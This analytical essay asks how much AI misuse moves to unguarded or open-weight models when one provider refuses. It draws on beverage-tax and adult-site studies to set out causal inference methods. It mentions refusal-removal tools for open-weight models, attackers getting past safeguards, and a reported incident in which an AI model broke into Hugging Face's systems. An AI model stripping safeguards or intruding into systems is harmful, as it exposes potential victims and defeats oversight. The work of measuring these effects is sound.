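# When one AI provider refuses: estimating how much misuse moves to models without the same safeguards

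## The displacement question and the concepts needed to test it

In the study of AI misuse, displacement is the movement of harmful requests from a provider whose model refuses them to a model that fulfills them. AI companies differ in what their models will help with, and a user can often reach several of these models within minutes. A company that tightens its rules may therefore prevent less harm than the requests it refuses would have caused. Economists have estimated similar effects for taxes and bans that cover only some sellers, but no one appears to have published an estimate for AI providers.

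When a hosted chatbot (one that runs on the provider's own servers) refuses to write a script for scam phone calls, the user may give up, rephrase the request until it answers, or open an account with another hosted service that has looser rules. They may also turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine, out of the developer's sight. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes a similar case, which the AI security company Alice found on a cybercrime forum. One user asked how to get past a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended software that removes refusals from open-weight models. This shows that the open-weight route exists and that people recommend it, but one forum thread isn't enough to estimate how many refused users take it.

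### Refusal policies and why they differ

A refusal policy is a provider's rule about which requests its model declines. Providers enforce it through safeguards, which are any measures that stop a model from serving harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review commissioned by the British government, describes how developers combine these measures. During training, the model learns from people's ratings of its answers. Developers also attack their own model and train it to refuse what the attacks elicited. Once the model is in a product, separate classifiers screen its inputs and outputs. Providers continue monitoring after release and can ban accounts.

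Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, still get past safeguards about half the time. Safeguards can also be too strict, and users complain that chatbots refuse innocuous questions.

Providers weigh these errors differently, and not always on principle. Restrictions can cost sales, because the coding ability that makes a model valuable to programmers is also useful for attacking networks, and a company that limits it to prevent attacks makes its model less useful to customers. Two companies with identical principles may also choose different safeguards because one has a weaker model that seems to need less protection. Some people object to providers making these decisions at all. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that removes refusals from open-weight models, complained to the US radio network NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public,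 that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. A developer that publishes a model's weights may train it to refuse but can't ensure that it keeps refusing, because anyone who downloads the model can alter it.

This variety causes the dispute. One view is that refusals only move misuse, because anyone refused by one model will find another that complies. The other is that friction stops some of it, because each extra step takes time, money or skill, and some users will give up.

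The supply of alternatives supports the first view. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. According to Michigan Public, by May 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that people had altered with one popular method for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. The head of Alice said that a laptop costing about $400 was enough to alter a model this way. These figures show what a refused user could do, but they don't measure how many people switched to these models from elsewhere, and many people download them for lawful purposes, such as security research.

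*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives the friction view a detailed model, in which a safeguard adds to the time a misuse attempt takes. The attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. One curve relates the time a novice spends on an attempt to its chance of success, and "willingness to pay" describes how long different novices will persist. Together they give an expected level of harm.

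The developer then hires a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and records how long the team needs to get a set of harmful requests answered. Account bans count as added hours. These delays shift the first curve so that success takes longer, and novices who would give up before succeeding are no longer counted. The final output, which the paper calls uplift, is the risk with the safeguarded assistant in use minus the risk if the developer had never deployed it.

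Other companies' models can affect this calculation through that last comparison. If an unguarded model, one that serves the requests the first provider refuses, is already available, then causing harm without the assistant takes less time, and the assistant's uplift shrinks. But the red team measures only how long it takes to defeat the assistant. Attacking the assistant can't reveal how long it takes to switch to another model, and the disagreement depends largely on that switching time. If switching takes ten minutes and the people who would do serious harm are prepared to spend weeks, this friction stops hardly any of them. It may still stop many idle or impulsive users, so both views can hold for different people.

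### A company rule that depends on the answer

Decisions already rest on an assumed displacement rate, the share of misuse prevented by a safeguard at one provider that reappears elsewhere. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests its models for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, and which safeguards it requires when it finds them. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A section on marginal risk covers the case where a rival develops or releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI writes that this could make severe harm more likely overall and make its own safeguards less effective at preventing it.

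If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has done this, OpenAI may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

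The condition about overall risk is effectively a claim about displacement. Suppose that nearly everyone whom OpenAI's models refuse already gets the same help from the rival. Relaxing the safeguard would then bring some of those users back and leave total misuse about the same. If half of them had given up instead, relaxing it would bring back that half's misuse, and the overall risk would rise. The section gives no method for distinguishing these cases. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says that its internal safety group will judge baseline risk by reviewing other developers' deployments and any public evidence of their safeguards. That review would provide evidence about which models exist, but not about what users do after a refusal.

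Under the framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a competitor's release in 2026 could change the safeguards that OpenAI attaches to a High rating but not the rating itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework, accordingly presents the clause as a response to a change in the "risk landscape".

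Fortune (2025) reported criticism centred on this clause. One worry is that each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the next a reason to do the same. OpenAI says it requires itself to stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". That requirement limits how far safeguards could weaken in a single step, but it does not provide the missing estimate of how much misuse moves to models without the same safeguards.

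The April 2025 wording appears still to apply, though probably not for long. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and another, Astra, had shown signs of reaching the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewriting as already under way. OpenAI's November report on two new models, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, still uses the High and Critical thresholds and places both models at Critical for cybersecurity. The clause on rivals covers systems at either level, so a mistaken guess about displacement could now affect safeguards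 on the most dangerous capabilities in the framework.

### The causal vocabulary

Estimating displacement instead of guessing at it requires some terms from statistics and economics. The adopting provider, A, is the one that introduces the safeguard under study. The others are non-adopting providers, and B is one of them.

Causal inference starts from potential outcomes, the outcomes a unit would have under each treatment it might receive, only one of which actually happens. Here the unit is a provider, the treatment is the safeguard, and the outcome is misuse, measured as the number of harmful requests the provider's model serves in a month. Suppose Y(1) is provider A's misuse in June with a new filter and Y(0) is its misuse in the same June without one. The effect of the filter is Y(1) − Y(0). If A turns the filter on, we can't observe Y(0), so the difficulty is finding a credible estimate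 of it.

This notation already contains an assumption, since Y(1) mentions A's filter and no one else's. Statisticians call it the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, and it has two parts:

- There is no interference between units, so that the treatment of one does not change the outcome of another. For AI providers this means that A's filter leaves the number of scam scripts that B's model writes exactly as it was.
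- There are no hidden versions of the treatment. The assumption fails if "A introduced a safeguard" means a polite refusal for some users and an account ban for others, because a banned user has much more reason to go elsewhere.

Interference violates the first part of SUTVA. For example, B's model might write more scam scripts because A turned on a filter. Each provider's outcome then depends on which providers have a safeguard. With two providers, B's misuse has four potential outcomes instead of two, and the number doubles with each provider added. Displacement is a form of interference, so anyone who assumes SUTVA in full has assumed that no displacement occurs.

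Researchers most often study policies of this kind with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated one. If A introduces its filter in April, a researcher takes the change in misuse at A from March to June and subtracts the change at B over the same months. The reasoning is that B went through the same season, news and trends among scammers, so its change shows what would have happened at A without the filter.

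That reasoning assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the treatment both groups would have changed by the same amount. If A built its filter because scammers had begun to favour A's model, misuse was already growing faster at A than at B, and B's change is a poor guide to what would have happened at A without the filter. This is a realistic danger because companies tend to introduce safeguards when something has gone wrong.

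Displacement biases the comparison even if A and B would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Each request that moves from A to B lowers A's count by one and raises B's by one, so subtracting one change from the other counts the move twice. If every blocked request moved to B, the filter's estimated effect would be twice the fall at A, although total misuse had not changed. For a given fall at A, the filter looks more effective as more of the blocked requests move to B. B is therefore unsuitable as a control, but its count is part of what is needed to measure displacement.

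Partial interference is the assumption that units affect each other within known groups but not between them. Users whom one image generator refuses may go to other image generators, for example, while misuse of coding assistants stays the same. A researcher could then use an unaffected group as the control when measuring both the fall in misuse at the adopting provider and the rise at competing image generators. The researcher must also assume where the groups end, which is hard to determine for general-purpose chatbots. One product may write code, draw pictures and draft scam scripts, so the boundary has to follow the type of request instead of the company. The control group must meet the parallel trends assumption, and a group distant enough to escape displacement may not resemble the adopting provider closely enough to meet it.

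### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The own effect is the change in misuse that a safeguard causes at the provider that adopts it. Economists would call this the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). It is negative if the safeguard works at all. The bypass effect is the change in misuse at a non-adopting provider caused by users who move there to avoid the safeguard, and it is normally positive. Each non-adopting provider has its own bypass effect, and for this purpose so does the use of open-weight models on private machines.

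The net effect is the change in total misuse, calculated by adding the own effect and all the bypass effects. It is what matters to a potential victim, regardless of which company's model wrote the script, and it is what OpenAI's condition about overall risk refers to.

The displacement rate is the share of the misuse prevented at the adopting provider that reappeared elsewhere. A rate of zero means that every blocked user gave up, and a rate of one means that all of the misuse moved and the total stayed the same. The rate doesn't show how much misuse the safeguard prevented at the adopting provider, so a strict safeguard with a high rate can still prevent more harm overall than a weak one with a low rate.

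The displacement rate could exceed one, because a user who moves to an unguarded model may ask it for more than they first wanted, or get more. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public that some altered models responded to talk of building a bomb with bubbly encouragement, and that he feared the effect on isolated people. He was describing the tone of a demonstration, and no one has shown that such encouragement leads to additional attacks. Still, his account is a reason to allow for the possibility that a refusal increases harm.

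The rate is also an average over requests. It could be close to zero because thousands of people who wanted an insulting poem lost interest, even if the few who wanted help with a weapon all moved to another model. For severe harms, the relevant rate is the one among people capable of causing them, and the rate for all refused requests could be badly misleading about that group.

These quantities also differ from the uplift that Clymer and colleagues calculate. Uplift compares a world with the guarded assistant to a world without the assistant, while the net effect compares the assistant with and without its safeguard. A developer could get closer to the net effect by subtracting the model's estimate of risk with safeguards from its estimate without them, but the difference would equal the net effect only if both estimates accounted for the user's ability to go elsewhere.

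### Why one provider's logs cannot settle the matter

A provider that introduces a safeguard will usually look at its own records first. Suppose it finds that it is serving a third fewer harmful requests, and it has good grounds for crediting the safeguard. It has then estimated the own effect, which is the safeguard's effect on the harmful requests that provider serves. It still does not know whether total misuse fell, because its logs look the same whether the missing users stopped or moved to another model.

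| What the refused user does | What the adopting provider's logs show | Total misuse | Who else could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | One harmful request fewer | Falls | No one |
| Rephrases and gets an answer | A refusal, then a request that may pass as harmless | Unchanged | No one |
| Goes to another hosted model | One harmful request fewer | Unchanged | The other provider, if it looks |
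| Runs an open-weight model | One harmful request fewer | Unchanged | No one |

If a user rephrases a refused request and the filter misses the new wording, the provider's count of harmful requests probably misses it too, since the provider is likely to use similar classifiers for both. The recorded fall in harmful requests then overstates even the own effect.

Pooling the logs of every hosted provider would help track users who move between them, but the count would still be incomplete. A non-adopting provider that sees no harm in a type of request has little reason to count it. Running a model on a private machine leaves no log with any company, and Michigan Public notes that these models can run without an internet connection. Bengio and colleagues find important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, which they attribute partly to developers releasing new models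 so quickly that there is little time to collect systematic data.

Instead of relying on the logs, a researcher can try to measure the harm itself, such as reported losses to phone scams. These figures include harm from misuse of every model, even those that nobody can observe. But they also include losses from scams that did not involve AI, so the effect of one company's filter may be too small to detect.

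## The Philadelphia beverage tax: how a bypass effect is estimated

When Philadelphia taxed sweetened drinks, researchers could count sales both inside the city and just outside it. No single AI provider has comparable records for both its own models and other providers' models. In January 2017, the city began charging distributors 1.5 cents per ounce of sugar-sweetened or artificially sweetened drink, which adds about a dollar to the price of a two-litre bottle if shops pass the tax on in full. The city wanted to fund community schools and pre-kindergarten places, and policy makers also hoped residents would drink less soda. But the tax applies only within the city, so people can avoid it by driving to the next county to buy the same drinks.

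*Association of a Beverage Tax on Sugar-Sweetened and Artificially Sweetened Beverages* (Roberto, Lawman and colleagues, 2019) compared sales at 291 chain stores in 2016 and 2017. Sales of taxed drinks in Philadelphia fell by 51%, from 2.475 billion ounces to 1.214 billion. Sales in the Pennsylvania zip codes bordering the city rose by 308 million ounces, or 24.4% of the city's loss. Including those purchases, the fall was 38%, according to Penn Medicine's *Philadelphia's sweetened drink sales drop 38 percent after beverage tax*. *Sustained Impact of the Philadelphia Beverage Tax on Beverage Prices and Sales* (Petimar, Gibson and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in 2018, when sales were down 50% in the city, or 35% after allowing for cross-border shopping, which means about 30% of the lost sales had moved outside the city.

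The 24.4% is one raw change divided by another. It is a good estimate of displacement only if neither total would have changed without the tax, but border sales might have grown anyway. A causal estimate also requires an estimate of what each group of stores would have sold in 2017 without the tax. *Estimation of Policy-Relevant Causal Effects in the Presence of Interference* (Hettinger, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for estimating those sales for both groups. A version appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Doubly robust estimation of policy-relevant causal effects under interference*.

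### Bypass and spillover

Statisticians often use "spillover" for any effect that a policy has on places that did not adopt it. Hettinger and colleagues use the word only when the policy's own effect extends to those places and adds to what the policy achieves, as when a vaccination mandate in one region also protects the region next door. They call it a "bypass effect" when people cross a border to avoid the policy, which reduces what the policy achieves.

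The distinction matters because the two effects bias a comparison with neighbouring areas in opposite directions. If the tax had also discouraged people in the suburbs from buying soda, subtracting the suburban fall in sales from the city's would understate the tax's effect. Bypass makes the comparison overstate the effect, because it counts each purchase that moved twice, once as a loss in the city and once as a gain in the suburbs.

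A beverage tax can raise sales in nearby untaxed shops if people go there to avoid it, and lower them if it also discourages buying outside the taxed area. *Investigation of spillover effects of a sugar-sweetened beverage tax on beverage purchasing* (2026) tested whether Seattle's tax had reduced buying in nearby parts of King County that did not border the city. It found no reduction. Over two years, soda sales there were 7% higher than the comparison area would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rise was larger in the first year, and significant. Some of it may have come from shoppers avoiding the tax. Sales totals show only the two effects combined, so an estimate near zero could mean that neither occurred or that they cancelled out.

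### From 2ⁿ potential outcomes to four

The unit of analysis in the Philadelphia study is a store, and the outcome is the number of ounces of taxed drinks it sells in four weeks. With interference, each of n stores has 2ⁿ potential outcomes, one for every pattern of taxed and untaxed stores. Hettinger and colleagues had data on 558 stores, so 2ⁿ has 168 digits. SUTVA would reduce this to two outcomes per store, taxed and untaxed, but it assumes that nobody shops across the border.

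The Philadelphia study uses an exposure mapping, an idea from the statisticians Peter Aronow and Cyrus Samii. This is a rule that reduces everyone's treatment status to the few features assumed to affect a given unit. Here the features are a pair, (z, h). z is 1 if the store is taxed and 0 if it isn't. h describes the neighbourhood, and its meaning depends on z. For an untaxed store, h is 1 if the store is next to a taxed region. For a taxed store, h is 1 if there is no untaxed region next door. The assumption is that a store would have the same sales under any two patterns of taxation that give it the same pair.

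| Exposure (z, h) | What it means | Stores with this exposure in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Untaxed, with no taxed region next door | Baltimore, and Pennsylvania counties away from the city |
| (0, 1) | Untaxed, next to a taxed region | Pennsylvania stores bordering Philadelphia |
| (1, 0) | Taxed, next to an untaxed region | All Philadelphia stores |
| (1, 1) | Taxed, with no untaxed region next door | None |

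The mapping relies on a strong assumption about shoppers. It gives a pharmacy in the middle of Philadelphia the same exposure as one across the street from an untaxed supermarket, because the city as a whole has untaxed neighbours. *Efficient nonparametric estimation with difference-in-differences in the presence of network dependence* (2025) describes the mapping as specific to the data that motivated it, so a researcher working on another policy would have to justify a different one.

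Hettinger and colleagues could check one part of it. They estimated the tax's effect on stores within six miles of Philadelphia but not adjacent to it, which the mapping would classify as unaffected. Sales there had risen slightly. They concluded that the group probably mixed affected and unaffected stores, so they dropped all 138 from the main analysis.

With four potential outcomes, the two effects of interest have short definitions. Let Y₁(z, h) be a store's sales after January 2017 under a given exposure, Y₀(z, h) its sales in the year before, and E[ ] an average across stores:

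ATT = E[ Y₁(1, 0) − Y₁(0, 0) | Philadelphia stores ]

ATN = E[ Y₁(0, 1) − Y₁(0, 0) | border stores ]

The ATT is the own effect at an average city store. The ATN, or average treatment effect on the neighbouring control, is the bypass effect at an average border store. The vertical bar means "among".

### What the data cannot show by themselves

Each formula contains a term that nobody observed. Philadelphia stores in 2017 have no record of their sales under (0, 0), and neither do the stores across the line. Difference-in-differences fills both gaps with the change at unaffected stores, so it needs a parallel trends condition for each effect:

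E[ Y₁(0, 0) − Y₀(0, 0) | Philadelphia, X ] = E[ Y₁(0, 0) − Y₀(0, 0) | unaffected, X ]

E[ Y₁(0, 0) − Y₀(0, 0) | border, X ] = E[ Y₁(0, 0) − Y₀(0, 0) | unaffected, X ]

X stands for characteristics the researchers recorded before the tax, including a store's drink prices and the income, house values and racial composition of its zip code. Conditioning on X makes the requirement easier to meet, since only stores with the same characteristics need to have followed the same trend. The conditions could still fail. For example, if wealthier people were giving up soda in 2017 regardless of the tax, wealth differed between the regions, and the researchers had no measure of wealth, the comparison would be biased.

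The two conditions don't have to use the same unaffected stores. Average household income was about $44,000 around the Philadelphia supermarkets and $51,000 around Baltimore's, but about $80,000 around the border supermarkets and $81,000 around the Pennsylvania stores further out. Hettinger and colleagues therefore compared Philadelphia's stores with Baltimore's, and the border stores with the more distant Pennsylvania ones.

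The argument also requires consistency, which means that a store's recorded sales are its potential outcome under the exposure it actually had. For this to hold, "taxed, next to an untaxed region" must be a reasonably uniform treatment, but stores did not all respond to the tax in the same way. Roberto and colleagues estimated that it raised prices by 0.65 cents an ounce at supermarkets and 1.56 cents at pharmacies. Mathematica's *The Impact of the Philadelphia Beverage Tax on Prices and Product Availability* found that stores further from untaxed competitors passed more of the tax on to customers. The ATT is still meaningful, but it measures the combined effect of the tax and the pricing decisions stores made in response.

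The other condition, positivity, is that a store with any given characteristics could have had any of the exposures in the comparison. If every border store were in a rich area and every distant store in a poor one, no distant store would be comparable to a border store, and a model would have to extrapolate.

### Regression, weighting, and doing both

All the estimators start with the change in each store's sales between a four-week period in 2016 and the same period in 2017, so seasonal differences don't affect the comparison. The annual effect is the average of the effects for the thirteen pairs of periods.

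The standard method is a linear regression called two-way fixed effects. With two groups and two periods, it gives the same answer as simple difference-in-differences. It assumes the tax has the same effect on every store, and in its usual form it does not let trends vary with a store's characteristics.

Outcome regression drops that restriction. The researcher uses only the unaffected stores to fit a model, μ(X), which predicts how sales would change at a store with characteristics X if the tax had not reached it. The effect is then the average gap between what happened at the exposed stores and what the model predicted:

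effect = average over exposed stores of [ (Y₁ − Y₀) − μ(X) ]

"Exposed" means Philadelphia stores when the target is the ATT and border stores when it is the ATN. The estimate will be poor if μ(X) does not model sales trends well.

Inverse probability weighting uses the propensity score, π(X), instead of a model of sales. The score is the probability that a store with characteristics X belongs to the exposed group rather than the comparison group. The method gives each comparison store a weight of π/(1 − π), so the stores that most resemble the exposed ones count most. A store with a score of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 9. At 0.99 the weight is 99, so a single unusual Baltimore pharmacy with that score could determine the result.

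The doubly robust estimator combines the two models. Let R be 1 for an exposed store and 0 for an unaffected one, and let P be the share of stores in the comparison that are exposed:

effect = average over all stores of w × [ (Y₁ − Y₀) − μ(X) ]

where w = [ R − π(X) ] / [ P × (1 − π(X)) ]

The weight w is positive for exposed stores and negative for unaffected ones, so the formula takes the average prediction error at the exposed stores and subtracts a weighted average of the errors at the unaffected stores. Only one of the two models, μ(X) or π(X), needs to be correct. If μ(X) is correct, the errors at the unaffected stores average zero whatever the weights, and the average error at the exposed stores is the effect. If μ(X) is wrong but π(X) is correct, the weighted unaffected stores have the same mix of characteristics as the exposed ones, so μ(X) is off by the same average amount in both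 groups and the subtraction cancels it.

In Baltimore, drink sales fell more at pharmacies in areas with fewer white residents, for reasons unrelated to any tax. Philadelphia's pharmacies were in areas with more white residents than Baltimore's, so the average Baltimore decline overstated how far Philadelphia's sales would have fallen without the tax. The adjustment raised the estimated loss per pharmacy in each four-week period from 20,500 ounces with two-way fixed effects to 23,900 with the doubly robust method.

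Hettinger and colleagues also tested the estimators on simulated data, for which they had set the true effects. With 250 stores and both models correct, the doubly robust estimates were off by about 0.2% or less on average, while two-way fixed effects missed the ATN by 59%. With only one model wrong, the doubly robust error stayed at or below about 4%. With both wrong, the doubly robust estimates missed the ATT by a third and the ATN by half, which was worse than the simple regression did on the same data. How the methods rank in that last case depends on how the researchers built the simulation, but the result shows that double robustness doesn't protect against error when both models are wrong.

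It also can't correct for false assumptions. Even if both models were perfect for the characteristics in X, the estimate could still be biased if an unrecorded characteristic drives the trends. And if Philadelphia shoppers had also gone to the stores assumed to be unaffected, the estimator would compare the border stores with the wrong baseline.

As a partial check, the researchers applied their estimator to periods before the tax, when the true effect should have been zero. Most of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. One exception was Philadelphia pharmacies, where sales were lower than expected in the second-to-last period before the tax. Stockpiling would have raised sales, so if anything, some people had started shopping outside the city before the tax began. These tests cannot show that sales in the groups would have stayed parallel in 2017 without the tax.

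### What the tax did on each side of the line

The annual estimates below are averages per store for each four-week period, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Store type | Own effect in Philadelphia (ATT) | Bypass effect at the border (ATN) |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarkets, grocery stores and mass merchandisers | −2.30 million oz (−2.98 to −1.64), a 54% fall | +1.14 million oz (0.72 to 1.64), a 44% rise |
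| Pharmacies | −23,900 oz (−34,400 to −12,100), a 15% fall | +39,500 oz (23,100 to 61,100), a 39% rise |

Using the border supermarkets as the control group would have turned a fall of 2.30 million ounces into an estimated fall of 3.44 million, because sales at those supermarkets rose by 1.14 million. That estimate is about 50% larger than the true own effect, and all of the excess is double counting.

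At pharmacies, soda sales rose more per border store than they fell per city store. The total gain at the border could still be smaller than the total loss in the city, because the data covered 140 pharmacies in Philadelphia and only 32 on the border. Some border customers may also have previously bought their drinks at city supermarkets, so part of the border gain may not have come from city pharmacies.

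Calculating a displacement rate requires totals, so each average has to be multiplied by the number of stores it covers. Philadelphia's 40 supermarkets and similar stores and its 140 pharmacies together lost about 95 million ounces per period. The 19 border supermarkets and 32 border pharmacies gained about 23 million. The gain was 24% of the loss, almost the same figure that Roberto and colleagues got from raw totals.

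Including the 138 stores that Hettinger and colleagues dropped brings the displacement rate to about 32%. The average gain at a supermarket in that group was only 0.14 million ounces, but the group contained 53 supermarkets, and together with the pharmacies they gained roughly 8 million ounces per period. The calculation is rough because the estimates for these stores came from a preliminary analysis with wide intervals. Still, bypass effects too small to matter at any one store can add up across many stores, and here they make up about a quarter of the displaced volume.

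The chain-store records that Roberto and colleagues used cover only about a quarter of the taxed ounces sold in Philadelphia, so soda purchases could have moved from supermarkets to corner shops within the city. Bleich, Dunn and colleagues (2021), in *Association of a Sweetened Beverage Tax With Purchases of Beverages*, recorded what customers bought at small independent shops and found 42% fewer taxed ounces per customer, relative to Baltimore. Displacement within the city would probably have raised that figure, although it does not measure how many customers came.

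Researchers can also follow shoppers instead of stores. *Philadelphia Beverage Tax and Association With Prices, Purchasing, and Individual-Level Substitution* used loyalty-card data from a national pharmacy chain and found that the volume of taxed drinks bought per card per month fell by 8.2%, again relative to Baltimore. Card data link a person's purchases over time, which store totals can't do, but they miss whatever that person buys from a competing chain.

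*Evaluation of Changes in Prices and Purchases* (2024) found no significant change in sales in the areas around five taxed cities, including Philadelphia, and so no clear evidence of displacement. The average change was −2.4%, with an interval from −12.8% to 8.1%. The study defined those areas by the first three digits of the zip code, which cover far more territory than the zip codes touching the city line. A 44% rise at a few dozen border stores could easily be too small to detect in an average over such a large area. Whether a researcher finds a bypass effect can therefore depend on which areas they count as neighbouring.

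Estimates of the own effect vary even more. *Impact of soda tax on beverage price, sale, purchase, and consumption* (2023), a review, lists falls of 39% to 50% for Philadelphia relative to Baltimore, but only 8.3% relative to the surrounding metropolitan area. Double counting cannot explain why the 8.3% figure is so small, because it would make the figure too large. The studies probably differ in which products and purchases they cover.

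### Distance, and a tax without an exit

If cross-border shopping explains part of the fall in city sales, the fall should be steepest near the border. Hettinger and colleagues found this pattern when they divided Philadelphia's pharmacies by location. Sales fell by 33% in zip codes next to untaxed Pennsylvania, by 10% in those next to New Jersey, where the crossing requires a toll, and by 6% elsewhere in the city. The last two estimates were not clearly different from zero. Neighbourhoods near the border also differ from the rest in income and prices, and a comparison by location can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of distance.

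Hettinger, Lee and Mitra (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Drivers of Policy Effect Heterogeneity Using Difference-in-Differences*, replaced the yes-or-no exposure with distance in miles. For each of a range of distances, they estimated what the tax would have done if every Philadelphia pharmacy had been that far from an untaxed zip code. The estimates adjust for earlier sales and prices, local deprivation, and price competition within the city. At two miles, the tax reduced sales by 33,900 ounces per pharmacy in each four-week period. At five miles, the reduction was about 16,000 ounces smaller. The effect levelled off at around four miles and was statistically significant at every distance.

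Where the border was too far away to be convenient, sales still dropped by some 18,000 ounces, which is evidence that many people bought less rather than shopping elsewhere. The additional drop near the border probably reflects purchases that moved across it. The own effect is therefore largest where shopping elsewhere is easiest. By the same logic, a safeguard could look most successful at the AI provider whose users have the best alternatives.

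The same paper measured price competition as the gap between a pharmacy's price and the lowest price in its neighbourhood. The estimated effect of the tax was close to zero where the gap was small, and levelled off once the gap reached about 1.5 cents an ounce, the size of the tax. Few stores combined a large price rise with little competition, so the estimate for small gaps relies on extrapolation. But the pattern is consistent with shoppers responding more to a cheaper bottle nearby than to the tax itself.

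Lee, Hettinger and Mitra (2023), in *Policy effect evaluation under counterfactual neighborhood interventions in the presence of spillover*, turned to the empty row of the exposure table. They wanted to know what the tax would have done in Philadelphia if the surrounding counties had taxed soda too:

E[ Y₁(1, 1) − Y₁(0, 0) | Philadelphia stores ]

No store has ever had the exposure (1, 1), so parallel trends alone cannot identify the effect of a region-wide tax. Lee and colleagues also assume that, among stores with the same characteristics, a tax on the neighbours would return to the city exactly the sales that the border area had gained. The effect is then the ATT plus those returning sales.

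The returning sales may not equal the ATN, because the two are averaged over different stores. Lee and colleagues construct an example in which the bypass effect falls from 0.55 where drinks are cheapest to 0.07 where they are most expensive. The average effect is 0.372 across border stores, which mostly charge low prices, while averaging the same effects over the prices of city stores, which are mostly mid-range, gives 0.275.

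In the real data, which covered only supermarkets, the city tax reduced sales of individual-sized drinks by 5,291 units per store in the city and raised them by 4,693 at border stores. Under a region-wide tax, about half of that gain, 2,334 units, would have returned to city stores, leaving them with a fall of 2,957. For family-sized drinks, the city's loss would have shrunk from 28,416 units to 20,898. On these figures, most of the fall in family-sized sales would have happened even if border stores had also been taxed.

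Lee and colleagues assume that under a region-wide tax, everyone who had driven to the suburbs to avoid the tax would go back to a city supermarket and pay it. This is hard to defend completely, because some would surely have bought less soda once the suburbs were no cheaper. Fewer sales would then have returned to the city, and a region-wide tax would have reduced consumption by more than they estimate.

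### Why a city border helps

Much of this estimate depends on geography. Shoppers have to drive out of the city to avoid the tax, so bypass fades within a few miles of the border and researchers can predict where shoppers will go instead. The researchers' first guess about the affected area, stores within six miles, was too narrow, but they could discover this from the data. Baltimore could serve as a control because it is similar to Philadelphia and too far away for its shops to have gained customers from the tax.

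The records are also unusually good. Retailers in the city and the suburbs scan the same barcodes, so ounces sold in either place can be compared directly, and the data cover a full year before the tax. Hettinger and colleagues had no sales data from New Jersey, so they could not estimate bypass there and could say only that it was perhaps smaller. Such gaps would be normal in data on AI providers, because private use of open-weight models goes unrecorded.

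## Adult websites: where use went when only some sites restricted access

People had to drive to avoid Philadelphia's soda tax, but a competing website is a click away, so nearly everyone might be expected to switch when one site restricts access. Two changes at Pornhub, the largest adult website, make it possible to check. In December 2020 it removed about 80% of its videos while its main competitors kept theirs. From 2023 it blocked visitors from most of the US states that had begun to require age checks, while its two largest competitors stayed open without checking anyone's age.

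### The age-verification laws

Louisiana's age-verification law took effect in January 2023, and 25 states had such laws by May 2026. Most apply to websites where at least a third of the material is pornographic. These sites must check that visitors are adults, for example by asking for government identification, and ticking a box is not enough. In Louisiana, fines can reach $5,000 for each day of violation.

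Pornhub responded in nearly all of these states by blocking everyone, including adults. The exceptions were Louisiana, where it uses an outside age-verification service, and Ohio, where it argued that the law did not apply to it. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest sites of the same type, kept operating as before. Their owner is Czech, and it was unclear whether a state could enforce its law against a foreign company. Georgia Tech researchers found that compliance was low among adult sites generally.

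Someone who found Pornhub blocked could go to XVideos, give up, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes an internet connection through a server somewhere else. Pornhub uses visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to work out where they are, so a Texan who connects through a server in California appears to be in California and can use the site.

A study of these laws has to use the date a site changed its behaviour, which may be months from the date in the statute. Texas's law was due to take effect in September 2023, but Pornhub didn't leave the state until March 2024, after a court fight and a lawsuit from the state's attorney general. Kellogg (2026), in *Age verification law for porn sites now in effect in Missouri*, reported that when Missouri's law came into force in August 2026, Pornhub had already left because of similar rules from the attorney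 general. Likewise, a study of an AI provider's refusals would have to use the date the provider turned on its filter, which may not be in the month it announced the policy.

### A panel that keeps VPN users in the right state

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from Comscore, which recruits people to install tracking software on their computers and phones. The data cover about 550,000 devices from January 2022 to December 2024. They include time spent on each of more than 200,000 adult websites, so a user who left Pornhub for an obscure competitor would still be in the records.

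Comscore also knows roughly where each panelist lives without inferring it from an IP address, which is a large advantage over most web data. Suppose that 100 people in Texas and 100 in California use Pornhub before a block that applies only in Texas. Afterwards, 54 of the Texans stop and 46 use a VPN to connect through California. Household records show 46 users in Texas and 100 in California, so difference-in-differences gives the correct fall of 54. Records based on IP addresses show none in Texas and 146 in California, so the estimated fall is 146, which is more than the number of Texans who used the site before the block. Real VPN users connect through many states and countries, so the error would be smaller but in the same direction.

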